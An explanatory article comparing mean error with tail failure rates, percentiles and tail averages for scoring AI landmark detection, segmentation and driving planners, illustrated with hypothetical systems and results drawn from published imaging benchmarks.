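# Reporting tail failure rates instead of mean error for AI perception and medical imaging

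## What an average error says and what it leaves out

Many AI systems take an image and return a position, an outline or a measurement, such as the tip of the chin on a skull X-ray, the edge of a tumour on a scan, or the distance to a pedestrian in a camera frame. Developers usually score these systems by their average error over a set of test images. A tail failure rate is instead the share of cases in which the error exceeds the largest acceptable error, which the tester sets beforehand. The name comes from a chart of errors arranged by size, in which the rare large errors form a thin tail at the far end.

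A mean error does not show how often a system makes large errors. *Deep Learning Techniques for Automatic Lateral X-ray Cephalometric Landmark Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition for software that finds 38 anatomical landmarks on side-view skull X-rays, which orthodontists use to plan treatment. The winning entry had a mean error of 1.518 mm over 150 test images and placed 75.7% of the landmarks within 2 mm of the correct position, a margin that clinicians widely accept. The other 24.3% were off by more than 2 mm, and from these figures a reader cannot tell whether all of them, some of them or none were off by more than 5 mm.

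A *case* is the unit that passes or fails, such as a patient, a scan or a single landmark. The *reference* is the answer the tester compares the system's output with. It is often the consensus of human readers, and is itself imperfect. The *error* is the measured difference between output and reference for one case, in physical units where possible. For a landmark on a flat image, it is the straight-line distance $\sqrt{\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2}$. Errors here are unsigned, so a diameter read 2 mm too long or 2 mm too short has an error of 2 mm. The *tolerance* is the largest acceptable error, which the tester sets before the test. The 5 mm tolerance used below is only an illustration.

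A test on 100 cases produces 100 errors, and their *distribution* shows how often each size of error occurs. Chai and Draxler (2014) noted in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?* that reducing a set of errors to one number "removes a lot of information".

### Six summaries of the same errors

Two hypothetical systems illustrate what an average error leaves out. System A errs by 1.5 mm in all 100 cases. System B errs by 1.0 mm in 90 cases and by 6.0 mm in the other 10. In the formulas, $e_i$ is the error in case $i$, $n$ is the number of cases, $\tau$ is the tolerance, and $e_{(1)} \le \dots \le e_{(n)}$ are the errors sorted from smallest to largest.

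| Summary | In words | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Total error divided by the number of cases | $\frac{1}{n}\sum e_i$ | 1.5 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Median | The middle error in order of size | $\frac{1}{2}(e_{(n/2)}+e_{(n/2+1)})$ for even $n$ | 1.5 mm | 1.0 mm |
| Root-mean-square error | Square root of the average squared error | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e_i^2}$ | 1.5 mm | 2.12 mm |
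| 95th percentile error | The smallest error that at least 95% of cases do not exceed | $e_{(\lceil 0.95n \rceil)}$ | 1.5 mm | 6.0 mm |
| Maximum | The largest error | $e_{(n)}$ | 1.5 mm | 6.0 mm |
| Tail failure rate at 5 mm | The share of cases with an error above the tolerance | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \mathbf{1}[e_i>\tau]$ | 0% | 10% |

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[e_i>\tau]$ equals 1 when the error exceeds the tolerance and 0 otherwise. If the system returns nothing for a case, there is no error to average, but the case still counts as a failure and adds 1 to the last sum.

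The two systems tie on mean error, but B is better on median error. B's error is half a millimetre smaller than A's in each of 90 cases and 4.5 mm larger in each of the other 10, so the differences cancel in the mean. Whether the smaller errors make up for the larger ones depends on what a 6 mm error does to a patient, which the mean doesn't measure.

A tail failure rate is also an average. *An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes* (2026) sets out the standard result that the probability of an event is the mean of a variable that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. The first and last rows of the table therefore differ in what they average. The first row averages errors in millimetres, so a very accurate case can offset a bad one. In the last row, which averages passes and fails, accuracy beyond what is needed to pass does not offset a failure in another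 case.

Published results contain pairs much like A and B. *Locating Cephalometric X-Ray Landmarks with Foveated Pyramid Attention* (2020) reports a mean error of 0.62 mm for the sella, a point at the base of the skull, and 0.97 mm for the supramentale, on the front of the lower jaw. Yet the system missed the sella by more than 4 mm in 1.33% of images and never missed the supramentale by that much. The sella's success rate was the same at 2, 2.5, 3 and 4 mm, so every error for that point was either within 2 mm or above 4 mm. Given that and the standard deviation of 2.11 mm, the misses must have been roughly 16 to 19 mm. Nobody could infer them from the mean alone, though there were too few to estimate their true rate well.

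Averages can also pool easy and hard points. *Tracing Like a Clinician* (2026) notes that earlier work had reduced the mean error to 1.23 mm over 19 skull landmarks, but errors for points in low-contrast or ambiguous regions consistently exceeded 2 mm. In the paper's own baseline system, one point on the lower jaw had an error of 5.70 mm.

The maximum error, by contrast, describes only the single worst result. *Geometric Deep Learning for Automated Landmarking of Maxillary Arches* (2025) tested a system on 3D scans of the upper jaws of ten newborns with cleft lip and palate, and found a mean error of 1.676 mm and a maximum of 6.360 mm. The maximum shows that an error above 6 mm occurred, but not whether such errors are rare. A larger test would probably find a larger maximum.

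### The mean as an area

The mean and the tail failure rate have an exact relation. Take any tolerance $t$, find the share of cases whose error exceeds it, and plot that share against $t$. The curve can only fall as $t$ grows, and it reaches zero at the largest error. The area under the whole curve is the mean error:

$$\text{mean error} = \int_0^\infty P(E>t)\,dt$$

Here $E$ is the error in a randomly drawn case. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states the result for any non-negative quantity, discrete or continuous, so it holds exactly for a finite list of test errors.

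The proof adds up the area case by case instead of threshold by threshold. An error of 6 mm exceeds $t$ only when $t$ is below 6 mm, so that case adds a strip 6 mm long and $1/n$ high to the area. Together, the strips for all cases have an area equal to the sum of the errors divided by $n$, which is the mean. *Lossy Compression of General Random Variables* (2021) gives the general proof and notes that the area stays the same if "exceeds" becomes "is at least".

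For system A, the curve stays at 100% from 0 to 1.5 mm, then drops to zero. For system B, it stays at 100% from 0 to 1.0 mm, then at 10% until 6.0 mm, so the area under it is also $1.0 + 0.1 \times 5.0 = 1.5$ mm. The tail failure rate at 5 mm is the height of the curve at that point, which is 0% for A and 10% for B. Many other curves have the same area but different heights at 5 mm.

Two different curves with equal areas must cross, because if one stayed above the other it would enclose more area. The curves for A and B cross at 1.5 mm. With a tolerance of 1.2 mm, A fails in every case and B in 10%. With a tolerance of 5 mm, A never fails and B still fails in 10%. The tolerance therefore determines which system has the lower tail failure rate, so the tester has to set it before seeing the results.

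Bi and Bennett (2003), in *Regression Error Characteristic Curves*, proposed plotting the same information inverted, as the share of cases *within* each tolerance. The mean is then the area above the curve. They join their plotted points with sloping lines instead of steps, so their areas are slightly below the sample mean (0.2209 against 0.2215 for one model). They also proved that if the mean absolute error and the mean squared error rank two models in opposite orders, their curves must cross. They wrote that a developer might want a model that fits almost every point loosely, or one that fits tightly but "suffers catastrophic failures on a few points". Systems A and B are extreme versions of these two models.

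In the competition on skull X-rays, an entry from Ocean University of China had a slightly lower mean error than one from Xidian University (1.616 mm against 1.621 mm) but placed more landmarks outside the 2 mm margin (26.4% against 24.5%). Zhang and colleagues took this reversal as a reason to report both measures. It is weak evidence about which entry was better, because they found no statistically significant difference in mean error between closely ranked teams.

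### How little a mean guarantees

The area picture also gives the worst failure rate that a known mean allows. Let $a$ be some size of error. Because the curve never rises, a rectangle of width $a$ and height $P(E \ge a)$ fits underneath it, and the rectangle cannot be larger than the whole area. Hence

$$P(E \ge a) \le \frac{\text{mean error}}{a}$$

This is Markov's inequality. With a mean of 1.5 mm and $a = 5$ mm, at most $1.5/5 = 30\%$ of cases can have errors of 5 mm or more. A test set of 100 cases can reach this bound with the same mean if 30 cases have errors of exactly 5 mm and 70 have no error. If only errors above 5 mm count, 29 cases at 5.17 mm and 71 at zero come close to the bound.

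A mean error of 1.5 mm is thus compatible with any failure rate at 5 mm from zero to just under 30%. This upper limit falls slowly as the error threshold rises, from 50% at 3 mm to 10% at 15 mm. A developer would need a mean of 0.05 mm to guarantee, from the mean alone, that no more than 1% of cases err by 5 mm or more. That is far below the 0.9 to 1.4 mm by which human observers vary on skull landmarks, according to *Tracing Like a Clinician*.

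Real errors seldom follow the worst pattern, and assuming a shape for their distribution greatly narrows the range of failure rates consistent with a given mean. If signed errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a mean size of 1.5 mm implies that about 0.8% of cases exceed 5 mm. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the same mean implies about 3.6%. The choice of distribution matters most in the tail, where a test has the fewest cases to check it against.

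### Root-mean-square error as a partial remedy

The usual advice for anyone worried about large errors is to square all the errors before averaging. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, recommends the root-mean-square error when large errors are especially undesirable. This metric does separate the two systems in the example, giving 1.5 mm for A and 2.12 mm for B. Squaring turns each of B's 6 mm errors into 36 and each 1 mm error into 1, so the 10 bad cases contribute 360 of the total of 450.

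What the squaring adds is a measure of spread. *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017) gives the identity

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{variance of the error sizes}$$

where MAE, the mean absolute error, is the mean in the table above. For B this reads $4.5 = 2.25 + 2.25$, and for A the variance is zero. But errors can spread in many ways, and only some of them put any case beyond 5 mm. All the sets of errors below have a mean of 1.5 mm.

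| Pattern of errors | Root-mean-square error | Share above 5 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm in every case (system A) | 1.50 mm | 0% |
| Normal distribution | 1.88 mm | 0.8% |
| Half the cases at 0 mm, half at 3 mm | 2.12 mm | 0% |
| Laplace distribution | 2.12 mm | 3.6% |
| 90 cases at 1.0 mm, 10 at 6.0 mm (system B) | 2.12 mm | 10% |
| 71 cases at 0 mm, 29 at 5.17 mm | 2.79 mm | 29% |
| 99 cases at 0 mm, 1 at 150 mm | 15.00 mm | 1% |

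Three of these patterns have the same mean error and the same root-mean-square error, yet their failure rates are 0%, 3.6% and 10%. The last pattern in the set has by far the highest root-mean-square error but fails in one case out of 100. Root-mean-square error rises when errors are larger and when they are more numerous, so a reader who sees only the result cannot tell how much each contributed.

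Geoscientists have argued over this for two decades. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, objected that the root-mean-square error mixes the average size of the errors with their variability and the number of cases. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura returned to the point in *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported* (Eos, 2017), noting that for a given mean absolute error over $n$ cases, the root-mean-square error can range from that mean to $\sqrt{n}$ times it. It reaches the upper limit when all the error is in a single case, as in the table's last row.

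Chai and Draxler defended the root-mean-square error on the ground that model errors are likely to be normally distributed. In that case it is enough to reconstruct the whole distribution, and in their simulations 100 cases were enough to recover the spread to within about 5%. The defence fails if the errors are not normal. For system B, a normal distribution with a root-mean-square error of 2.12 mm predicts failures at 5 mm in 1.8% of cases, but the true rate is 10%. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, concluded that neither measure is inherently better, since minimising RMSE picks out the most likely model when errors are normal and minimising MAE does so when they are Laplacian. That settles which measure to use for fitting and comparing models under a known error distribution, which is a separate task from counting harmful errors.

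Reporting both mean absolute error and root-mean-square error narrows the range of possible failure rates, though often by little. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A co-evolving agentic AI system for medical imaging analysis*, tested an AI agent that measures how deep a colon tumour has grown into the surrounding tissue. Over 105 tumour specimens, it had a mean absolute error of 2.047 mm and a root-mean-square error of 3.091 mm, which they describe as expert-level accuracy. Applying Markov's inequality to the squared errors shows that at most $3.091^2/5^2$, or about 38%, of specimens could have errors above 5 mm. The two averages are consistent with no errors that large, or with such errors in more than a third of specimens. One of the rival models in the same test, Quilt-LLaVA, had a mean error of 78 mm and a root-mean-square error above 550 mm. Those figures are possible only if at least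 one answer was wrong by nearly four metres, and a single such answer can dominate both averages.

Both sides of the geoscience dispute asked for more than one number. In Eos, Willmott and his co-authors urged showing the distribution of errors alongside any summary, and Chai and Draxler concluded that assessing a model often requires several metrics. Some recent imaging papers report more than one. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) describes a method that marks the parts of an image a human should check. It reports the mean, median, and 90th and 95th percentiles of the marked area because "a mean can hide heavy tails". *Beyond Segmentation* (2026), on locating the openings of the coronary arteries in heart scans, gives the mean, median and maximum error, along with the share of cases in each of four grades from optimal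 to failed. It uses grades because a model with no failures could still be systematically less precise than the human annotators, which a failure rate alone would not show.

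## Choosing between the mean, a failure rate, a percentile and the worst case

The best way to summarise a system's errors depends on how harm grows with error. Let $h(e)$ be the harm that an error of size $e$ causes, in whatever unit matters to the user, such as minutes of extra work or injuries. The expected harm per case is the average of $h$ over the test cases:

$$\text{expected harm} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(e_i)$$

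The mean error matches this quantity for one shape of $h$ and the tail failure rate for another. For many other shapes, neither does.

### How harm grows with error

If harm is proportional to error, then $h(e)=ce$ for some constant $c$, and the expected harm is $c$ times the mean error. One example is a clinic where staff check every outline the software draws and correct it by hand. An outline with twice the error takes roughly twice as long to fix, and nobody treats a patient on the uncorrected version. Systems A and B both have a mean error of 1.5 mm, so they would create the same amount of work for this clinic.

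If the harm $h(e)$ is zero for errors up to the tolerance $\tau$ and a fixed amount $H$ for larger errors, then the expected harm is $H$ times the tail failure rate, whatever the mean error is.

Some software for treating strokes has a limit of this kind. *Improving automatic cerebral 3D-2D CTA-DSA registration* (Downs, van der Sluijs and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that aligns an earlier 3D scan of the brain's blood vessels with the 2D X-ray images doctors use to guide a catheter to the clot. A neural network estimates the alignment, and an optimisation routine then improves it step by step. The routine usually succeeds only if it starts close enough to the right answer, within its "capture range". Starting 5 pixels off is about as good as starting 15 pixels off, because the routine can correct either error. Far outside the range, a few pixels more or less also make no difference.

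The capture range was about 20 pixels for the routine alone and 40 pixels with the network's help. The 40-pixel limit is not perfectly sharp, since it is where the median result began to go wrong. Before any alignment, the patients' scans were off by 26 pixels on average, which is inside the larger range, but the 95th percentile was 55 pixels, so at least one patient in 20 started outside it. In a test on 20 patients, the program aligned 14. The final error averaged 7.62 mm over all 20 patients but 2.13 mm over the 14 successes, so the other six must have averaged about 20 mm.

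Harm can also start at a limit and keep growing beyond it. Suppose an error above $\tau$ causes a fixed harm $H$, plus $c$ for every further millimetre. If $F$ is the tail failure rate and $m$ is the average amount by which failing cases overshoot the tolerance, then

$$\text{expected harm} = F\,(H + c\,m)$$

Neither the mean nor the failure rate shows how severe individual failures are. A collision rate, for example, gives a car hitting a pedestrian at 15 metres per second the same weight as a bump at walking pace. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) instead scores a self-driving car's planned path by the square of the car's speed when it hits a pedestrian. The score is zero if the car hits nobody and 225 if it hits someone at 15 metres per second.

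### Comparing the candidates

A failure rate doesn't measure how far failures exceed the tolerance, as a third hypothetical system shows. System C errs by 1.0 mm in 90 cases, as B does, but by 60 mm in the other 10. At a tolerance of 5 mm, both fail in 10% of cases, but B's failures exceed the tolerance by 1 mm and C's by 55 mm. If each failure does one unit of harm plus a tenth of a unit per millimetre of excess, the expected harm per case is 0.11 units for B and 0.65 for C.

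The *tail average* distinguishes the two systems. It is the mean error over a fixed share of cases with the largest errors, such as the worst 10%. The measure is common in finance, where it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and a percentile of losses is called value at risk (VaR).

| Summary | What the tester must choose | What it leaves out | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Nothing | How the errors are spread | 1.5 mm | 1.5 mm | 6.9 mm |
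| Tail failure rate at 5 mm | A tolerance | The size of errors on either side of the tolerance | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 90th percentile error | A percentage | The size of errors beyond the percentile | 1.5 mm | 1.0 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 95th percentile error | A percentage | The size of errors beyond the percentile | 1.5 mm | 6.0 mm | 60.0 mm |
| Maximum | Nothing | All cases but one | 1.5 mm | 6.0 mm | 60.0 mm |
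| Tail average, worst 10% | A percentage | Errors outside the worst 10% | 1.5 mm | 6.0 mm | 60.0 mm |

The percentile and the failure rate are both read from the same curve. The 95th percentile error is at most 5 mm exactly when the failure rate at 5 mm is at most 5%. Someone who reports a percentile therefore doesn't have to choose a tolerance, and readers can compare the result with their own. But they do have to choose which percentile to report, and that choice matters as much as the choice of a tolerance would. At the 90th percentile, for example, C looks better than A because all ten of C's 60 mm errors lie above that percentile.

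A percentile can also jump when one more case is bad. If a system like C had five bad cases in 100, its 95th percentile error would be 1.0 mm. With six, it would be 60 mm, while the failure rate would only move from 5% to 6%. A percentile normally settles near its true value as the test set grows, but it may keep jumping if the share of bad cases is close to the cutoff, which is 5% for the 95th percentile. The failure rate does not jump this way, although when it is small, its chance error is large relative to the rate itself.

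The percentile of a combined error can also exceed the sum of the separate percentiles. Suppose a system measures the length between two landmarks, each landmark is off by 6 mm in 4% of cases and otherwise perfect, and the two errors are independent and add. The 95th percentile error is zero for each landmark, but at least one landmark is wrong in 7.84% of cases, so the 95th percentile error of the length is 6 mm. Wongpiromsarn notes that value at risk is not a *coherent* risk measure because it can break the rule that a combined risk should not exceed the sum of its parts. The tail average obeys this rule. Over the worst 5% of cases, it is 4.8 mm for each landmark and about 6.2 mm for the length, which is below the sum of 9.6 mm.

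The maximum doesn't require a tolerance or a percentage, but it depends on the size of the test. If a system fails badly in 1% of cases, a test on 20 cases has an 18% chance of including such a failure, a test on 100 has a 63% chance, and a test on 1,000 is almost certain to include one. The same system tends to look worse on a larger test. A single mistake in the reference can also set the maximum. For robustness, *FastSurfer-CC* (2025), a paper on software that outlines the bundle of nerve fibres between the halves of the brain, uses the 95th percentile of the distances between two outlines instead of the maximum.

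The tail average uses the size of every error in the tail. For test results sorted from smallest to largest, it is the mean of the last $k$ errors, where $k$ is the chosen share of $n$. *RankSEG-RMA* (2025) uses the mirror image for scores where higher is better, averaging the lowest 5% or 10% of images in street scenes and in scans of livers and kidneys. Wongpiromsarn gives the general definition, which for a finite test becomes

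$$\text{tail average} = \min_{\beta}\left\{\beta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(e_i-\beta,\,0)\right\}$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the share of cases in the tail. The percentile error at level $\alpha$ is a value of $\beta$ that gives the minimum. For system C and the worst 10%, that value is 1.0 mm. Ten cases exceed it by 59 mm each, which is 5.9 mm per case over all 100. Dividing by 0.1 gives 59 mm, and adding back the 1.0 mm gives 60 mm. The 5.9 mm is also the area under the failure curve to the right of 1.0 mm. The tail average thus takes the percentile and adds the part of the mean that the percentile leaves out.

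A tail average depends on a few extreme values, so it stabilizes slowly as the test set grows and is sensitive to mistakes in the reference. *Touchstone Benchmark* (2024), which compares programs that outline organs on CT scans, includes an average over the cases that score below the 10% quantile, which was far lower than the ordinary average. The paper suggests that either the programs need to improve on hard cases or some of the reference outlines are wrong. Somebody has to look at the worst cases to find out which, because it can't be determined from the tail average alone.

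With only 20 test cases, the 99th percentile error, the tail average over the worst 5% and the maximum all equal the largest error. The median number of test cases in medical imaging competitions up to 2016 was 20.

### When the choice changes the result

That median comes from a review of 150 competitions by Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*. They re-ranked the entrants in the 2015 tasks in which software outlined something in an image, using different rules. One rule used the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between the software's outline and the reference, and another used a version that ignores the largest 5% of gaps. In one task, the entry in tenth and last place under the first rule came first under the second. When they summarized the Hausdorff distance across cases by the median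 instead of the mean, almost every team changed places in some tasks.

The tenth-to-first result concerns a percentile of the points along one outline, not a percentile of cases, so it does not directly compare the case-level summaries in the table above. Some of the changes in ranking were also probably noise. When the researchers redrew the test cases at random, the winner reliably stayed first in only 21% of tasks with a standard overlap score and 9% with the trimmed Hausdorff distance.

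A later competition applied a percentile to the cases themselves. *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (2020) asked teams to outline surgical instruments in video frames from inside the abdomen. The organisers scored each frame by the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when two outlines match exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. They ranked teams separately for accuracy and robustness, and based the robustness ranking on the 5th percentile of the scores over 2,880 frames. The team that ranked first for accuracy came fourth for robustness, with a 5th percentile of 0.34 against 0.52 for the leader. In a harder task that required software to tell several instruments apart, the same team came first for accuracy and fifth for robustness.

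The accuracy ranking was based on how many rivals a team beat in pairwise significance tests, not on mean scores. In the simpler task, the robustness winner had a slightly higher mean score than the accuracy winner (0.89 against 0.88). The mean and the 5th percentile therefore put those two teams in the same order, and the apparent conflict between average and tail came from the test-counting rule.

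Four of the ten teams in the simpler task tied for last place in the robustness ranking with a 5th percentile of 0.00. That score means that a system missed completely in at least about 5% of frames, but the actual share could have been 6% or 30%. *Segmenting Medical Instruments in Minimally Invasive Surgeries using AttentionMask* (2022), which tested another system on the same frames, warns that a score of 0.00 does not imply that a method misses every instrument. The share of frames with no overlap would have separated any of the four teams whose miss rates differed.

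Other competitions rank the entrants on each case and then average the ranks. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes a brain tumour contest that did this within each hospital and then gave every hospital equal weight, so that large sites would not dominate. The equal weighting is reasonable, but ranks do not reflect the size of errors. System C beats system A in 90 cases out of 100, so its average rank is 1.1 against A's 1.9. C would still win if its ten errors of 60 mm were 600 mm.

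In driving, the choice of measure also affects which situations count as the worst. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, compared three planning systems for self-driving cars on 151 difficult scenes. The usual score is the average distance between the planned path and an expert driver's path. They also checked whether the plan added a danger that the expert's path avoided, such as failing to yield to a cyclist. Poutine had the smallest average distance (2.44, against 2.62 for RAP), but it added a danger in 65% of scenes, compared with 51% for RAP. Part of the reason is that a small deviation towards a cyclist can be worse than a large one away.

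Sun and colleagues then checked whether two planners, RAP and Poutine, perform poorly on the same scenes. The table gives the share of RAP's worst scenes that were also among Poutine's worst.

| Scenes that count as worst | By distance from the expert | By human raters' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 3% | 20% | 20% |
| Worst 10% | 56% | 25% |
| Worst 30% | 59% | 54% |
| Worst 50% | 61% | 70% |

Distance looks like a much steadier way to find hard scenes than the raters' scores at a cut-off of 10%, but the order reverses at 50%. The paper argues that added danger is steadier than either, because 73% of the scenes where RAP added a danger were also dangerous for Poutine. However, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 53%, because the human labellers flagged 80 scenes for Poutine, about half of the total. For the worst 10% by distance, the overlap was 56%, and chance would produce only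 about 11%. There is good evidence that the results depend on the measure and cut-off, but not that one measure finds a truer set of hard cases.

Wongpiromsarn gives an example in which the choice of summary statistic alone changes how two actions rank. A car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If it holds its speed, the chance that someone steps out and is hit is 0.1%. If it slows gently, some pedestrians think it is letting them cross, and the chance rises to 1%, but the impact is softer. The harm score is again the squared speed at impact.

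| Summary of the harm score | Hold speed | Slow gently |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Collision rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Tail average, worst 1% | 22.5 | 175 |
| Tail average, worst 0.1% | 225 | 175 |
| Maximum | 225 | 175 |

Holding speed is better by the mean and the collision rate, and slowing is better by the maximum. By the tail average, holding speed is better until the tail shrinks below about 0.13% of outcomes, after which slowing is better. Braking hard and moving a metre to the side both avoid a collision altogether, but braking hard worsens traffic flow and comfort, and moving aside worsens lane-keeping. Which of the four options the car should take depends on both the risk measure and the limit the designer sets on it. A designer who requires the 99.9th percentile of the harm score to be zero has in effect capped the chance of a collision at 0.1%, and under that rule holding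 speed is the best choice. The probabilities are invented, so the example shows that such reversals can happen, but not that they are common.

### Who argues for tail measures in health AI

Chakraborty (2026) makes the most explicit recent argument in *Beyond P-Values*, an essay on medical AI that keeps learning after hospitals start to use it. Chakraborty holds that clinical harm is concentrated in rare, severe errors, and that averages treat these errors as noise. For example, software that predicts deaths in intensive care may do well overall but go badly wrong for patients with unusual combinations of diseases. These patients may be fewer than 5% of cases, but the predictions influence whether doctors escalate treatment. Chakraborty proposes that hospitals monitor the expected harm among the worst 5% of errors, alongside other measures, and that regulators set limits on it.

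The evidence in the essay is thin. Its only numerical demonstration is a simulation of a model that drifts over 12 months. A standard measure of how well the model ranks patients by risk stays at about 0.83, while the tail average rises from 0.08 to 0.28 and crosses a safety limit by month six. But the model's average calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual risk, crosses its own limit by the same month. The simulation therefore shows that a ranking measure can miss a problem, but not that the tail average finds anything the mean calibration error would not. Chakraborty also acknowledges that health care outcomes are sparser than financial data and often incomplete, which makes any tail estimate harder.

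The essay's formula averages all losses at or above the chosen percentile, which works for smooth distributions but not for system B. There, the 90th percentile error is 1.0 mm and no error is smaller, so the formula would average all 100 cases and return 1.5 mm instead of 6.0 mm, the mean of the worst ten cases.

Organisers of imaging benchmarks use tail measures for a more practical reason, which is that a method with a good average can still fail completely on some images. The instrument competition ranked robustness separately because its organisers wanted to examine worst-case performance. They looked through the 100 worst results and found that small, transparent, crossing and partly hidden instruments caused most of the failures. *RankSEG-RMA* calls worst-case evaluation crucial for safety-critical uses. These are judgements about what matters to patients, and none of the benchmarks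 followed patients to test whether a tail measure predicts harm better than a mean does.

### The case for the mean

In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, the statisticians Altman and Royston (2006) objected to cut-offs in medicine because splitting a measurement into two groups throws away information and treats people just either side of the line as if they were very different. A failure rate has the same problems. With a tolerance of 5 mm, an error of 5.1 mm counts as a failure but one of 4.9 mm does not, and an error of 60 mm counts no more than one of 5.1 mm.

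The objection is strong where the threshold is arbitrary. *Beyond Ground Truth* (2026) tested a method for spotting bad outlines of teeth in 500 images. With a minimum Dice score of 0.60, 110 of the outlines (22%) were failures, and with a minimum of 0.80, 343 (69%) were. The testers could have set the minimum anywhere between those two values. Where harm does begin at a limit, the lost information is about differences that do not matter to the user. For example, if the optimiser already starts within its capture range, a better start does not help the stroke patient.

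Testers who have no natural cut-off can check whether their conclusions depend on the one they chose. In the study on teeth, the new method's ability to separate good outlines from bad hardly changed across the five cut-offs (between 0.82 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing), even though the number of failures tripled. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026), on growths in the bowel, defines failure as a Dice score below 0.50 and likewise repeats the analysis at other cut-offs. Such a check supports a comparison between methods, but testers who report the failure rate itself still need a cut-off they can defend.

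A failure rate also counts a case barely over the limit as a full failure, even though some of these cases may be harmless. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) counted an image slice as a failure if the Dice score for the spleen was below 0.5. The failures clustered in slices at the edge of the organ, where almost no spleen was visible. When the visible area is that small, an outline only slightly out of place can miss most of it. Switching to the mean Dice score would not solve this problem, because the same slices would lower the mean. A better measure of error would help, as would a second, larger tolerance for serious failures.

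Developers can also optimize for the tolerance itself. A company could reduce errors of 5.1 mm to 4.9 mm and report fewer failures, with no real benefit to patients. The failure rate also stays the same when a failed case gets worse, so a developer could replace B with C without affecting it. Reporting a tail average next to the failure rate would reveal the difference.

Averages can also be manipulated, especially through missing results. The preprint of the competition review, *Is the winner really the best?* (2018), found that 82% of tasks gave no information about how they handled missing results, and warned that this allows entrants to manipulate their rank. If missing results are left out of the mean, a system can improve its score by returning nothing on hard cases. *Automated segmentation of pediatric neuroblastoma on multi-modal MRI* (2025) describes a competition to outline childhood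 tumours that instead gave empty outlines an infinite distance error. But a single infinite value makes the mean infinite, however good the other results are. A failure rate avoids this problem by counting each empty outline as one failure.

The strongest practical argument for the mean is that it is easier to optimise. Developers train most image models by adjusting them in small steps that reduce a penalty. A small change to an output almost always changes the mean error slightly, but it changes the number of failures only if a case crosses the tolerance. The failure rate therefore gives almost no information about which adjustments to make. Planning software has a similar constraint. Wongpiromsarn notes that existing methods for computing the best path under a rulebook work only with expected values and with penalties that add up along the path.

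This is a reason to train on averages, but not to report only averages. Improving the mean can also go together with improving the tail. *RankSEG-RMA* reports that its method improved the average over the worst 5% and 10% of images on all five datasets in its worst-case test. Developers have to measure whether a given change helps the tail.

The mean also gives more stable rankings. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that rankings by mean were significantly more stable than rankings by median when they resampled the test cases, and the instrument competition's robustness ranking was less stable than its accuracy ranking. With a small test set, the mean may be the only summary that can distinguish two systems, though the difference it measures may not matter much to the user.

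The mean at least reacts to very large errors. It rises from 1.5 mm for system B to 6.9 mm for system C, while the median stays at 1.0 mm and the 90th percentile and failure rate are also unchanged. *FastSurfer-CC* reports the mean and the median together because a gap between them suggests that a method sometimes makes large errors. Human annotations can show the same gap. *Heidelberg colorectal data set for surgical data science* compared five annotators' outlines of the same surgical instruments and found a median Hausdorff distance of 12.8 but a mean of 89.3, mainly because some annotators had overlooked an instrument entirely. The gap is a warning sign that is easy to compute, but it does not distinguish a few enormous errors from a larger number of moderate ones.

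Researchers sometimes report a tail figure but base the decision on the mean alone. *Task-Aware Bitrate Thresholds for Codec-Robust Ultrasound Segmentation* (2026) measures how far a hospital can compress ultrasound images before software outlines them poorly. It defines the safe limit as the strongest compression at which the mean Dice score over 299 scans is at least 0.84, compared with 0.869 for uncompressed images. It also reports the 5th percentile at every setting, to reveal poor results for individual patients that the mean would hide, but this percentile does not affect the limit. If the outlines guide treatment, the limit should depend on the 5th percentile or on a failure rate.

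### Publishing the whole error curve

Developers could answer many of these objections by publishing the full curve of errors, with their chosen tolerance marked on it. A reader can use that curve to find the mean, the maximum, the tail average, any percentile and the failure rate at any tolerance. If the developer chose a tolerance of 5 mm, someone who needs 3 mm can read off the failure rate at 3 mm without asking for the data.

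The curve's shape can also suggest a cause of the errors. *auditor* (2018), a software package that draws the curves Bi and Bennett proposed, gives an example in which almost no predictions are accurate until the tolerance reaches a certain size, and then most are. It takes this as a sign of a consistent bias in the model. System A has a similar curve, and if its errors all point in the same direction, a simple correction might remove them. Tuning a system to the 5 mm tolerance would also show in the curve, which would drop steeply just before 5 mm because an unusually large number of cases would have errors just under it.

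A failure curve can include missing outputs if the tester counts them as infinitely large errors. The curve then levels off at the share of missing outputs instead of falling to zero. The rest of the curve remains readable, whereas even one infinite error would make a mean infinite.

When the curves of two systems cross, as those of A and B do, a hospital that can buy only one still has to decide which tolerance matters. A developer who publishes a curve without marking a tolerance can later point to whichever part of it looks best. The tolerance therefore has to be chosen before the test and marked on the graph, and the failure rate at that tolerance has to be the stated result.

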